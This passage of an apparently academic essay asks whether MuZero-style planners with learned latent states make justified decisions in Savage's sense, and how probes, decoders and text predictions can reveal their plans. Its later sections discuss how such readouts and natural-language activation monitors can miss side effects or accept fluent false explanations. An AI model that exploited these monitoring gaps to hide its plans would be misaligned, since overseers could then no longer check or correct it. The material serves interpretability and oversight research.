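$$Q(B) = P(B)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[U(g)-U(f)\mid B]}{\mathbb{E}[U(g)-U(f)]}$$

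where $P$ and the averages on the right belong to the finer description. The inferred probability $Q$ agrees with $P$ for every event only if the average advantage of $g$ over $f$ doesn't depend on which event happens. Aumann's man breaks this condition because $100 is worth 10 to him if his wife lives and 2 if she dies. The formula gives 0.5 × 10/6 = 5/6 for her survival, the same wrong figure that the observer reached earlier.

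We may care less about the probabilities than about whether the best choice in the small world is also the best in the larger one. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, prove that two conditions together are enough. The first concerns utility, which must combine the part the decision-maker considers, $u_1$, with the part left out, $u_2$, in the form

$$u = u_1 + u_2 + k\,u_1u_2$$

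for some constant $k$. Each part must depend only on its own events and decisions. The other condition is that the events the decision-maker considers are statistically independent of those left out. If $k = 0$, the two parts simply add up and independence isn't needed.

We can write the man's utility in this form, where his wife's survival is the part left out and $k$ is positive because money is worth more to him if she lives. But a bet on her survival isn't independent of her survival. His two bets each have an even chance of paying $100, so they look equal in a small world that omits her, but they are worth 5 and 3 to him.

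MuZero's designers choose its small world when they choose its reward. If a game has an animated background that nobody cares about, they lose nothing by leaving it out. A delivery robot rewarded only for speed may do badly in the larger world, because driving faster can also break things, so its choice of speed affects both parts of the utility. But checking these conditions requires knowing what the small world omits. Savage was dissatisfied with his account of small worlds because it seemed impossible to verify without "taking the grand world much too seriously".

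### A latent state as a consequence

If consequences can be coarse, a latent state that merges coffee and tea might qualify as the consequence "a drink", with a utility of 1, and the theory wouldn't require more detail. Modica quotes a letter to Aumann in which Savage admitted that his own consequences were not "ultimate" and doubted that an ultimate analysis exists.

A consequence in one of Savage's small worlds is coarse because someone has grouped a set of possibilities together, however roughly. For a latent state, an outsider has to work out which possibilities it covers, and several groupings may fit. Suppose we try to write out MuZero's decision in Savage's form and can't settle whether its latent state for option A covers $x$ or $y$. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, uses the term "option uncertainty" for cases where an agent can't assign a unique consequence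 to every state, and argues that this is incompatible with Savage's theory for small worlds. In MuZero's case, though, only the person applying the theory is uncertain, because MuZero never considers $x$ or $y$.

Grouping outcomes by their average worth also commits the agent to one attitude to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rule that lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose option A gives an equal chance of 0 or 10, and option B gives a certain 4. If the function squares the probability, A is worth 0 + 0.5² × 10 = 2.5, so B is better. An agent whose latent state represents A as a certain 5 can't account for the spread of outcomes. The bins in some of MuZero's value predictions might preserve that spread, but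 its search uses only the average.

### Consistent preferences

Savage's representation theorem seems to offer a way around these difficulties. If an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, some combination of probabilities and utilities matches its choices, so we might not need to find either inside MuZero.

A single choice is easy to describe as maximizing expected utility. MuZero gives every move a number, so its ranking of moves can't contain a cycle. We can pretend that each move is certain to lead to its own outcome and use the move's number as that outcome's utility. We could describe a lookup table's choice in the same way.

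Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that even the full theorem doesn't show that an agent has the probabilities and utilities the theorem assigns. We can describe a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes is hit on the head and acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires, while his preferences among acts stay the same. Holmes now wants Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain act would put her there, yet he still prefers to keep her safe. The theorem's assignments depend only on his preferences, so they still match the beliefs and desires he had before the blow.

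To close this gap, a defender has to assume that the functions in the theorem describe the agent's real credences and utilities, an assumption Meacham and Weisberg call Representation Accuracy. If it is an empirical claim, they argue, we have no evidence for it, because people's preferences regularly violate the axioms and we have never studied anyone whose preferences satisfy them. If it is true by definition, any agent with credences and utilities already maximises expected utility, so telling it to do so is pointless. Suppose MuZero gives check with a queen that a bishop can capture. On the definitional reading, as long as MuZero's preferences are consistent, we would have to say that it doubted the bishop could capture the queen or didn't mind losing her, and count the blunder as rational.

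Meacham and Weisberg raise two objections to a weaker claim the defender could fall back on, that an agent ought to act as if it maximised expected utility. First, this only repeats that the agent's preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, which the argument assumed at the start. Second, the standard is too weak. In their example, Jones expects the most utility from drinking a glass of old whisky but prefers to pour it down the sink. He still meets the standard as long as his choices match those of some possible puritan who maximises expected utility.

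Numbers other than probabilities can also represent the agent's choices. Meacham and Weisberg replace each probability $p$ below 1 with $1/(1-p) - 2$, which turns 0, 0.5 and 0.75 into −1, 0 and 2. The new numbers violate every axiom of probability, but they keep events in the same order of likelihood, and an agent with a suitable decision rule could use them to make the same choices. The philosopher Lyle Zynda proposed in 2000 that such differences are only notation, so that an agent can really regard A as more likely than B but not as 0.5 more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this discards too much. People decide almost instantly whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they take longer to choose between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien, presumably because those two probabilities are closer.

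The size of the differences in value between moves matters in MuZero too, since its search gives more simulations to a move with a large lead. But the search has no likelihoods of outcomes to compare.

MuZero also doesn't clearly have one set of preferences for a theorem to describe. Its loss doesn't require a latent state's value to equal the next predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next latent state. A move may therefore rank first after 10 simulations but not after 50. Each ranking can be consistent on its own, so we can't use consistency to decide which one to act on.

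Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, starts with probabilities and utilities instead of deriving them from preferences. The basic principle is dominance, which in its simplest form requires an agent to prefer an act that turns out better in every state. If option C always pays 1 more than option A, dominance justifies choosing C without any theorem about preferences. An agent that stores only 6 for C and 5 for A can make the same choice, but it can't use this argument because it doesn't know what either option pays in each state.

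### Correct answers for one reward

MuZero's designers might defend its choices as correct. Grimm and colleagues proved that when a model gives every deterministic policy its true value, the best policy in the model is also best in the environment. This defence doesn't depend on what the latent states represent or whether the agent has credences. A designer who wants to maximize reward has an excellent reason to deploy such an agent.

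*Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) treats any expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares the decision to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. How convincing the comparison is depends on the case. Savage's gambler knows the prizes and the odds, whereas an agent that has only correct values is more like a gambler who knows only the average payout of each slot machine. That gambler can choose the best machine, but if the casino halves one jackpot, the gambler can't tell from the old averages which machine is now best.

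Similarly, the guarantee covers only the reward for which the model gives correct values. If the goal changes so that $x$ is worth less, an agent whose model puts $y$ in place of $x$ will overvalue option A.

### A good record and the optimiser's curse

Trained networks don't have exact values for chess or Atari, so we trust MuZero because acting on its values has worked. This support is inductive, like our reason for trusting a barometer, and it is weakest for unfamiliar options, where He and colleagues found the largest errors.

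Choosing between options can also make good estimates misleading. When an agent picks the option with the highest of several noisy estimates, that estimate tends to be too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described this problem in 2006 and called it the optimiser's curse.

Suppose option A is really worth 5 and option B is worth 4. The agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, and the two errors are independent. There are four equally likely cases:

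| Estimate of A | Estimate of B | Choice | Estimated worth | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | A | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | A | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | B | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | A | 4 | 5 |

The estimates for each option are right on average. But the agent expects 5.25 on average from the option it chooses, and gets 4.75.

We can now add an unfamiliar option C that is worth 2, with an estimate that is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. Half the time the estimate is 7, which beats everything else, so the agent takes C. It now expects 6.125 on average but gets 3.375, which is less than it would have got without C. No one could have foreseen this from a good record with A and B.

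Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand:

$$\text{revised estimate} = \alpha\times\text{estimate} + (1-\alpha)\times\text{prior expectation}$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimation error, so noisier estimates move further toward the average. If options of this sort are worth 4 on average with a variance of 1, the weight is 1/2 for A and 1/26 for C. An estimate of 6 for A becomes 5 and an estimate of 7 for C becomes about 4.1, so the agent chooses A.

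Modica arrives at a similar correction from doubts about small worlds. Modica's decision-maker suspects that the description of the problem leaves something out, and therefore doesn't treat an act that seems to guarantee consequence $x$ as being exactly as good as $x$. If $v(x)$ is the worth of the consequence, $u(x)$ is the worth of the act that seems to guarantee it, and $\bar x$ is a neutral consequence for which the two are equal, then

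$$u(x) - u(\bar x) = \alpha(x)\,\big[v(x) - v(\bar x)\big]$$

with $\alpha(x)$ between 0 and 1. Modica interprets $\alpha$ as partly a measure of trust in one's own model. With a neutral worth of 4 and an $\alpha$ of 0.5, an act that seems certain to bring something worth 10 is worth 7.

MuZero has no such weight for its latent states. Averaging over many simulations helps if their errors are independent, but the simulations all come from the same model. The policy prior also keeps the search away from many options like C. Spieler and Behnke's penalty for disagreement between value networks is closer to Smith and Winkler's remedy, because it lowers the estimates that look least certain.

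The optimizer's curse also affects people and image-based planners, but an agent that represents outcomes can examine a suspiciously high estimate. If an estimate of 7 rests on a 1% chance of winning 700, for example, the agent could check whether that chance is real. MuZero can only break the 7 down into predicted rewards and a later value, and searching deeper with the same model may repeat the error.

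### The agent's own reasons

Reliability might not be enough for justification even without the curse. In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour described Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his power. His power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour argued that the belief is unjustified because Norman has no reason, from his own point of view, to think it true. Philosophers who think justification depends on reliability can disagree.

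MuZero is in a similar position to Norman. The search selects option A because it scores 5 and the alternative scores 4, and a rollout can also show that a reward is predicted at the second step. The walker can give "I would get wet" as a reason, but MuZero's training provides no such outcome to cite.

Decision theory judges a choice by the agent's own credences and utilities. Suppose a walker's forecast gives a 10% chance of rain, and leaving the umbrella has an expected value of 9, while taking it has 5. Leaving it is reasonable even if the walker then gets soaked. Suppose MuZero chooses option A, which it estimates at 5, and gets 0. If A had an even chance of yielding 10 or 0, MuZero took a good gamble and lost. If A always yields 0, its estimate was wrong. The estimate is 5 in either case, and training then lowers it slightly. Other people can find out which case it was by trying A many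 times, but apart from any spread in its value bins, MuZero had no forecast that would make its choice reasonable despite the result.

Even if decision theory only sets a standard for choices and doesn't require anyone to reason in its terms, that standard depends on the chooser's beliefs and aims. A strong chess player who moves on instinct can meet it without calculating anything, but the player still has beliefs and aims. To apply it to MuZero, we would have to use the real probabilities or the designers' own, and would then only be repeating that its choices are correct.

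### How human deliberation compares

People don't list complete outcomes either. They divide their lives into small worlds and often rely on evaluations they made long ago. Someone may avoid a restaurant for years without remembering what was wrong with the meal. People are also less consistent than the theory requires. Meacham and Weisberg point out that many of us would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. If a justified choice required Savage's full descriptions and perfectly consistent preferences, hardly any human choice would qualify, so it would be unfair to hold MuZero to that standard.

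The comparison is weaker when a coarse description is no longer adequate. Aumann and Savage noticed that "winning $100" was too coarse for the man whose wife was ill, and they could discuss whether to split it into winning $100 if she lived and winning $100 if she died. A diner who remembers that the fish was bad can try the restaurant again after hearing that it has a new cook. MuZero can refine its evaluation by searching further, but it can't split "a drink worth 1" into coffee and tea unless its latent states happen to preserve the difference. Otherwise it has to learn the distinction from new rewards.

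People sometimes lack that information as well. Momennejad and colleagues found that their participants adjusted only partly when the connections between states changed, which suggests that they were using stored predictions. A diner who remembers only that the restaurant was bad can't work out whether the new cook makes a difference, and has to eat there again to find out.

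## Can such an agent's plans be read?

A classical chess program can print its predicted line of play, and anyone who knows the rules can see which pieces it would lose. Part of MuZero's plan is just as easy to read, because every branch of its search tree is a known action. An observer can list the moves MuZero searched, how often it tried each one and the values it computed. The observer can also play those moves on a real board to see where they lead, but MuZero's latent state may not match the resulting position. If the dynamics function has lost the information about a bishop that can capture the queen, the observer's board will still have the bishop on it.

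Reading the rest of the plan requires a mapping from each imagined state to a claim about the world, such as "the bishop can capture the queen". It also requires evidence that the claim affects the choice, for example that MuZero would value the line differently if the latent state contained no bishop. Meeting both conditions might not satisfy every theory of content, but it would let someone foresee a bad move and find out what produced it.

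Researchers read an agent's latent states with probes, like those Li and colleagues used to recover the board from Othello-GPT, and with decoders, which reconstruct the whole observation. To test whether what they read affects the agent's choice, they edit the latent state and let the rest of the agent run, as Li and colleagues also did with their model.

### Reading and changing a plan in Sokoban

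In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) met both conditions for an agent that plays Sokoban. The player must push four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is model-free, so it has no search tree, and even the actions it plans are hidden inside its network.

The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict from these numbers whether the agent would later push a box off a square, and if so in which direction. Other probes predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which direction. The probes did far better than similar probes trained on the raw observation, so they were not simply computing the plan themselves. The predicted directions usually formed connected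 paths from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the decoded plans predicted what it then did more accurately.

For the interventions, they built levels with a short route and a longer one. A probe has a vector $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$, such as "left" or "never". To insert an answer into the plan, they added its vector to the square's numbers $g$:

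$$g' = g + w_k$$

They inserted "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the longer route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random vectors of similar size. Making it push a box along a longer route worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

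The network's layout made this easier, because each group of 32 numbers corresponds to a square of the puzzle. Bush and colleagues also had to guess which facts the agent would plan with. MuZero might not have such a layout, or plan with facts that researchers can guess. Its actions are easy to read, but its latent states need not describe what those actions do.

### Decoding MuZero's search tree

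Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero together with a decoder on two board games and three Atari games. The board games were Go on a 9-by-9 board and Gomoku, in which a player wins by placing five stones in a row. They added two terms to MuZero's usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda_d \sum_{k=0}^{K} \ell_d\big(o_{t+k},\, \hat o^{(k)}_{t+k}\big) + \lambda_c \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_c\big(s_{t+k},\, s^{(k)}_{t+k}\big)$$

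The first new term, the reconstruction term, compares the real observation $o_{t+k}$ with $\hat o^{(k)}_{t+k}$, the decoder's reconstruction from the latent state after $k$ imagined steps. The second, the consistency term, compares that latent state with the encoding of the real observation. Training used rollouts of $K = 5$ steps. Guei and colleagues set the reconstruction weight $\lambda_d$ to 1 in the board games and 25 in Atari, and used the consistency term only in Atari.

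The decoder made no large, consistent difference to how well the agents played:

| Game | Without decoder | With decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo rating) | 1000 | 1089 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1000 | 1049 |
| Breakout (score) | 383 | 359 |
| Ms. Pacman (score) | 3,733 | 4,529 |
| Pong (score) | 20.1 | 19.7 |

An advantage of 89 Elo points corresponds to winning about 62% of games.

When Guei and colleagues decoded the encoder's latent states for recent games into images, the stones in Go and Gomoku were in the right places. The Atari images had the right outlines, but the ball was missing in Breakout and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry. The decoder did worse on situations from the start of training, which were unfamiliar to the final network. It drew blurry stones where there were none and left out bricks and ghosts.

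Imagined states became harder to decode as the rollout got longer. In the board games, the decoded pictures were still good after a few steps but blurry after 20. In Atari, small moving objects and the score display were often blurred or wrong. Guei and colleagues also reduced each picture to a few numbers and plotted whole games as paths. In the board games, the decoded path stayed close to the real one even when the model ran on its own from the first move. In Atari, it stayed close only when the rollout was restarted from a real observation five steps earlier.

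They then decoded a whole search tree from Gomoku. The decoder drew the board accurately at nodes for legal positions. At other nodes, where the search had placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after the game was over, the pictures became blurry. Yet the values at nodes past the end of the game remained consistent. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the value still correctly favoured Black. Across 500 games, the predicted values stayed accurate for about 10 steps past the end.

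A blurry picture can be a sign that a node matches no legal position, but the node's value may still be right, because MuZero learns in training to keep predicting the final result after a game ends.

Guei and colleagues also measured how errors in value build up. They averaged the predicted values along a rollout and compared the result with the average of the values computed from real observations. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 steps gave much smaller errors than a single value did, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at about 0.2, although the latent states kept getting worse. In Pong, the error also stayed within limits, but averaging didn't reduce it, which suggests the values were consistently too high or too low.

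One study of MuZero concludes that it plays well with an inaccurate model because search averages out many of the model's mistakes. The study's tests of longer searches support this for the board games, where more simulations improved play. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, however, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. The networks were small and trained with only 16 or 18 simulations per move, so the point at which more search worsens play may differ in larger systems.

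### A decoder can change the model

In these experiments, the decoder's errors also trained the encoder and the dynamics function. The loss therefore required the latent states to encode the board, so these agents' states did depict the world. The decoded search tree shows what a MuZero-style agent can represent when it is trained to be readable, but not what the original MuZero represents.

It is hard to tell how much of the pictured information the extra loss added to the latent states. In Breakout, the decoded pictures were mostly wrong when $\lambda_d$ was 15 or less and much better at 25 or more, and the consistency term also made them markedly clearer. The playing scores showed no clear trend with $\lambda_d$, which suggests that the agent could play without much of what the better pictures showed. But a small $\lambda_d$ also weakens the decoder's training, so the latent states may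 have contained the information even though the decoder failed to extract it. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) had earlier found that adding a reconstruction loss to MuZero didn't fundamentally change the role of planning but did make the model more accurate.

The change may be welcome to someone who wants a readable agent, since they can deploy the version trained with the decoder. Someone who wants to inspect an existing agent can instead freeze it and train a decoder afterwards. *LePlanner* (2026), which describes a controller that plans inside a learned world model, uses a decoder of this kind only for diagnosis. *Mind the Gap* (2026) does the same for a version of LeWorldModel that plans at two levels of detail. It first checks the decoder on encodings of real images, then applies it to predicted states. The decoder still produced recognisable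 pictures from the predicted states, so the planner's failures probably didn't come from a complete loss of visual information.

That check may not work for MuZero. De Vries and colleagues found that its imagined states can lie far from its encoded ones. Training the decoder on imagined states, each paired with the observation that actually followed, would avoid this mismatch, but a powerful decoder might then work out the board from the moves alone.

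*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) shows that a probe that works on real states can fail on imagined ones. Vakalis tested three LeWorldModel networks trained on Cheetah, a simulated running robot. A linear probe could read the robot's speed from encodings of real observations, explaining 58% to 61% of the variation. Vakalis then applied different motor commands in both the simulator and the model and compared their effects on speed after five steps. The effects the probe read from the imagined states were less accurate than a prediction of no effect.

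The latent states as a whole had moved in roughly the right direction. But the part of the movement that the probe translates into speed was almost unrelated to the real effect, and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. The model may have predicted the wrong speed, or it may have encoded speed in imagined states in a different way that a linear probe can't decode. Either way, the probe would mislead anyone using it to read the plan. The failure was less severe in five networks of a related design, so researchers have to test each model separately, by carrying out some of the imagined actions and comparing the real results with the predicted ones.

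### A decoder can fill in what is typical

A decoder always produces an image, even when the latent state lacks some of the information needed to draw it. Suppose a latent state doesn't contain the position of a ball, and the ball is on the left in 90% of the training images and on the right in the rest. A decoder that minimises squared error will draw a ball on the left at 90% brightness and a faint one on the right at 10%. It will draw the same picture even when the ball is on the right. The brightnesses only reflect how often the ball was on each side in the training images, but a reader would mistake the picture for a fairly confident forecast.

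Hegde, Popov and colleagues probably saw an effect of this kind in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026). They trained a robot model to predict encodings of camera frames and the actions of human demonstrators, then froze it and trained a decoder to turn the encodings into images. In one task, a robot arm had to lift an object while two large grey boxes wobbled in the scene without affecting anything. Linear probes explained none of the variation in the boxes' positions. The decoder sometimes left the boxes out of the imagined frames and sometimes drew them in the wrong place, which Hegde and colleagues attribute to the decoder rather than the model.

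The remedy is to measure how much of the picture depends on the latent state. *LePlanner* compares its decoders with a program that always outputs the average image. In a task where a robot pushes a block, the decoder's error was 3.7 times smaller than that program's. The decoder was accurate enough to locate the block, but not accurate enough for blur in its images to count as evidence about the world model. In a simpler task with two rooms, the decoder reconstructed new images almost perfectly, so mistakes in the decoded rollouts more likely come from the world model. Unusual scenes are a harder test, because a decoder that draws only what is typical will get them wrong.

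Tools that translate a language model's internal activity into text have a similar weakness. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an internal state in words and another to recover the state from the description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this method and reports that the true account of a state beat accounts of other states in all 320 comparisons, but beat fluent accounts containing one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) and *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describe ways to limit false claims. However, Bazzani and Mossing also found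 that longer training can make the descriptions less useful for some audits.

### Information can be present but unused

Even an accurate decoder may pick up information that does not affect the agent's choice. Language-model agents, which often write out their reasoning, are a good place to look for this problem. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers therefore also want to read plans from the models' internal activity.

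Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to do this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. They trained probes to recover the map from its internal activity just before it began to reason. A probe using a small neural network labelled about 70% of the squares correctly overall and 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe labelled 39.1% correctly on the same grids. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average but showed walls poorly.

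In one comparison, accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterward. Accuracy in decoding the next action rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Longer plans were hard to recover at either point. The best decoder predicted the next five actions correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model acted on its map by comparing its actions with the best moves on each decoded map. The actions matched 82.5% of the time. Among actions that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been correct on the decoded map, which suggests that the model was pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map of the grid. Two facts weaken this evidence. The actions matched the best moves on the real grid more often than those on the decoded maps. Also, two of the four possible moves in an open grid often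 shorten the path, so some of the agreement on mistakes would occur by chance.

Interventions are a stronger test than probes, and here they gave little evidence that the model uses the map to choose its actions. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or goal was somewhere else. Doing this in a single layer, at the places where the probes had read the map, didn't change the model's behaviour. Its choices changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at the tokens (units of text) that described the grid or came just before the action. The model may store the map in several places, so that editing one has no effect, or the probes may have found a copy that it doesn't use to choose its actions. In Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent, by contrast, editing a single layer was usually enough to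 redirect the agent.

To test MuZero in this way, researchers would have to edit an imagined state, because editing the current one would change every branch of the tree.

### Silence is not evidence of safety

Suppose the delivery robot rewarded only for speed has two equally fast routes, and on one of them it will knock over a vase without slowing down. Its model may represent the ends of both routes with the same latent state, just as it could with coffee and tea. Even a perfect decoder could not then recover whether the vase broke, so the broken vase would be missing from the decoded plan. If vases are usually intact in the decoder's training images, it might even draw this one intact.

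Hegde and colleagues' experiments show how much of a scene a latent state can leave out. Their robot model wasn't trained on rewards, but it didn't have to represent objects that affected neither the task nor the actions. Across six tasks, linear probes explained 80% of the variation in task-relevant facts, such as the positions of the robot and the object it was handling, but none of the variation in grey boxes and other distractors. For a comparison model that had to reconstruct images, the probes explained 78% and 73%, respectively. Leaving out distractors is useful for controlling a robot, but a person checking the plan for side effects may need that information.

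Relevant information can be missing from a picture too. The ball in Breakout is essential to the game, but it takes up only a few pixels of a 96-by-96 image, so a decoder can leave it out with little effect on its training score. The ball's absence from Guei and colleagues' pictures doesn't show that the agent had stopped representing it.

Accurate reward predictions don't help us read such an agent's plans. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2, a planner for simulated robots, on the Cheetah task. All five predicted reward with small errors, but they differed widely in how well they predicted the robot's movements. The largest model was among the best at predicting reward but the worst at predicting movement, and it performed very badly. The evidence comes from one task and one family of models, but it shows that checking predicted rewards can miss large errors in what a model predicts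 will happen.

Designers can fill a known gap by training the model to predict the missing effect, for example whether anything has broken. They have to list the effects in advance, and the extra training changes the model. A reconstruction loss covers everything visible without a list, but the latent state may still omit small objects.

An overseer could also check the plan without interpreting the latent states, by taking the planned actions from the search tree and running them in a separate simulator that does describe the surroundings. If the simulator is accurate, the vase will break there, whatever the robot's own model contains. That would be enough reason to stop the plan, though it wouldn't show what the robot predicted. However, MuZero searches again after every move, so the plan is only provisional and the overseer would have to repeat the check each time.

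### A planner that predicts in words

Designers can avoid much of this work by making the predictions readable from the start. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests such a planner on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. An agent might have to find a plate, clean it at the sink and put it in a cabinet. At each step, a language model proposes four actions, and a second model, the world model, predicts in text what the agent would observe after each one. A third model, the critic, estimates the probability of eventual success from each prediction, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

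The predicted text is a claim about the world that anyone can read and compare with what happens. The text is also part of the critic's input, so researchers can change a prediction and see whether the choice changes. In MuZero, they would first have to find out how the latent state encodes the claim.

On 274 test games, this planner succeeded 66.4% of the time. Taking the most common of the four proposed actions, without any predictions, gave 56.9%. When Gao and colleagues replaced the predicted observations with the true ones, success rose to 70.4%. Wrong predictions may explain little of that four-point gain, because the true observations came with an updated list of available actions, which the predictions lacked. With the true observations but without that list, the planner succeeded 65.3% of the time.

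Because prediction and evaluation are separate, Gao and colleagues could also test the critic on its own. For each of 195 pairs of actions, they ran both actions several times from the same situation to estimate which was more likely to succeed. The critic ranked 57% of the pairs correctly when given the true results of both actions. It ranked 11 of 12 pairs correctly when one action had always led to success and the other never had. So a reader who understands every prediction may still not understand why the critic prefers one of them.

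The world model's predictions were word-for-word correct for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects. If the agent is about to open a closed cabinet, the model outputs its single most likely description of the contents. If that description mentions a plate, a reader can't tell from the wording how likely the plate is. The text can also leave out side effects that the environment doesn't report.

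Gao and colleagues used this planner mainly to develop a training method. In the full method, the world model's predictions and the critic's estimates help to train the policy. The trained policy had a success rate of 87.5% on ALFWorld, compared with 63.5% for standard training with a similar amount of experience. But it acts alone, without running the world model, so it produces no predicted consequences for anyone to read beforehand.
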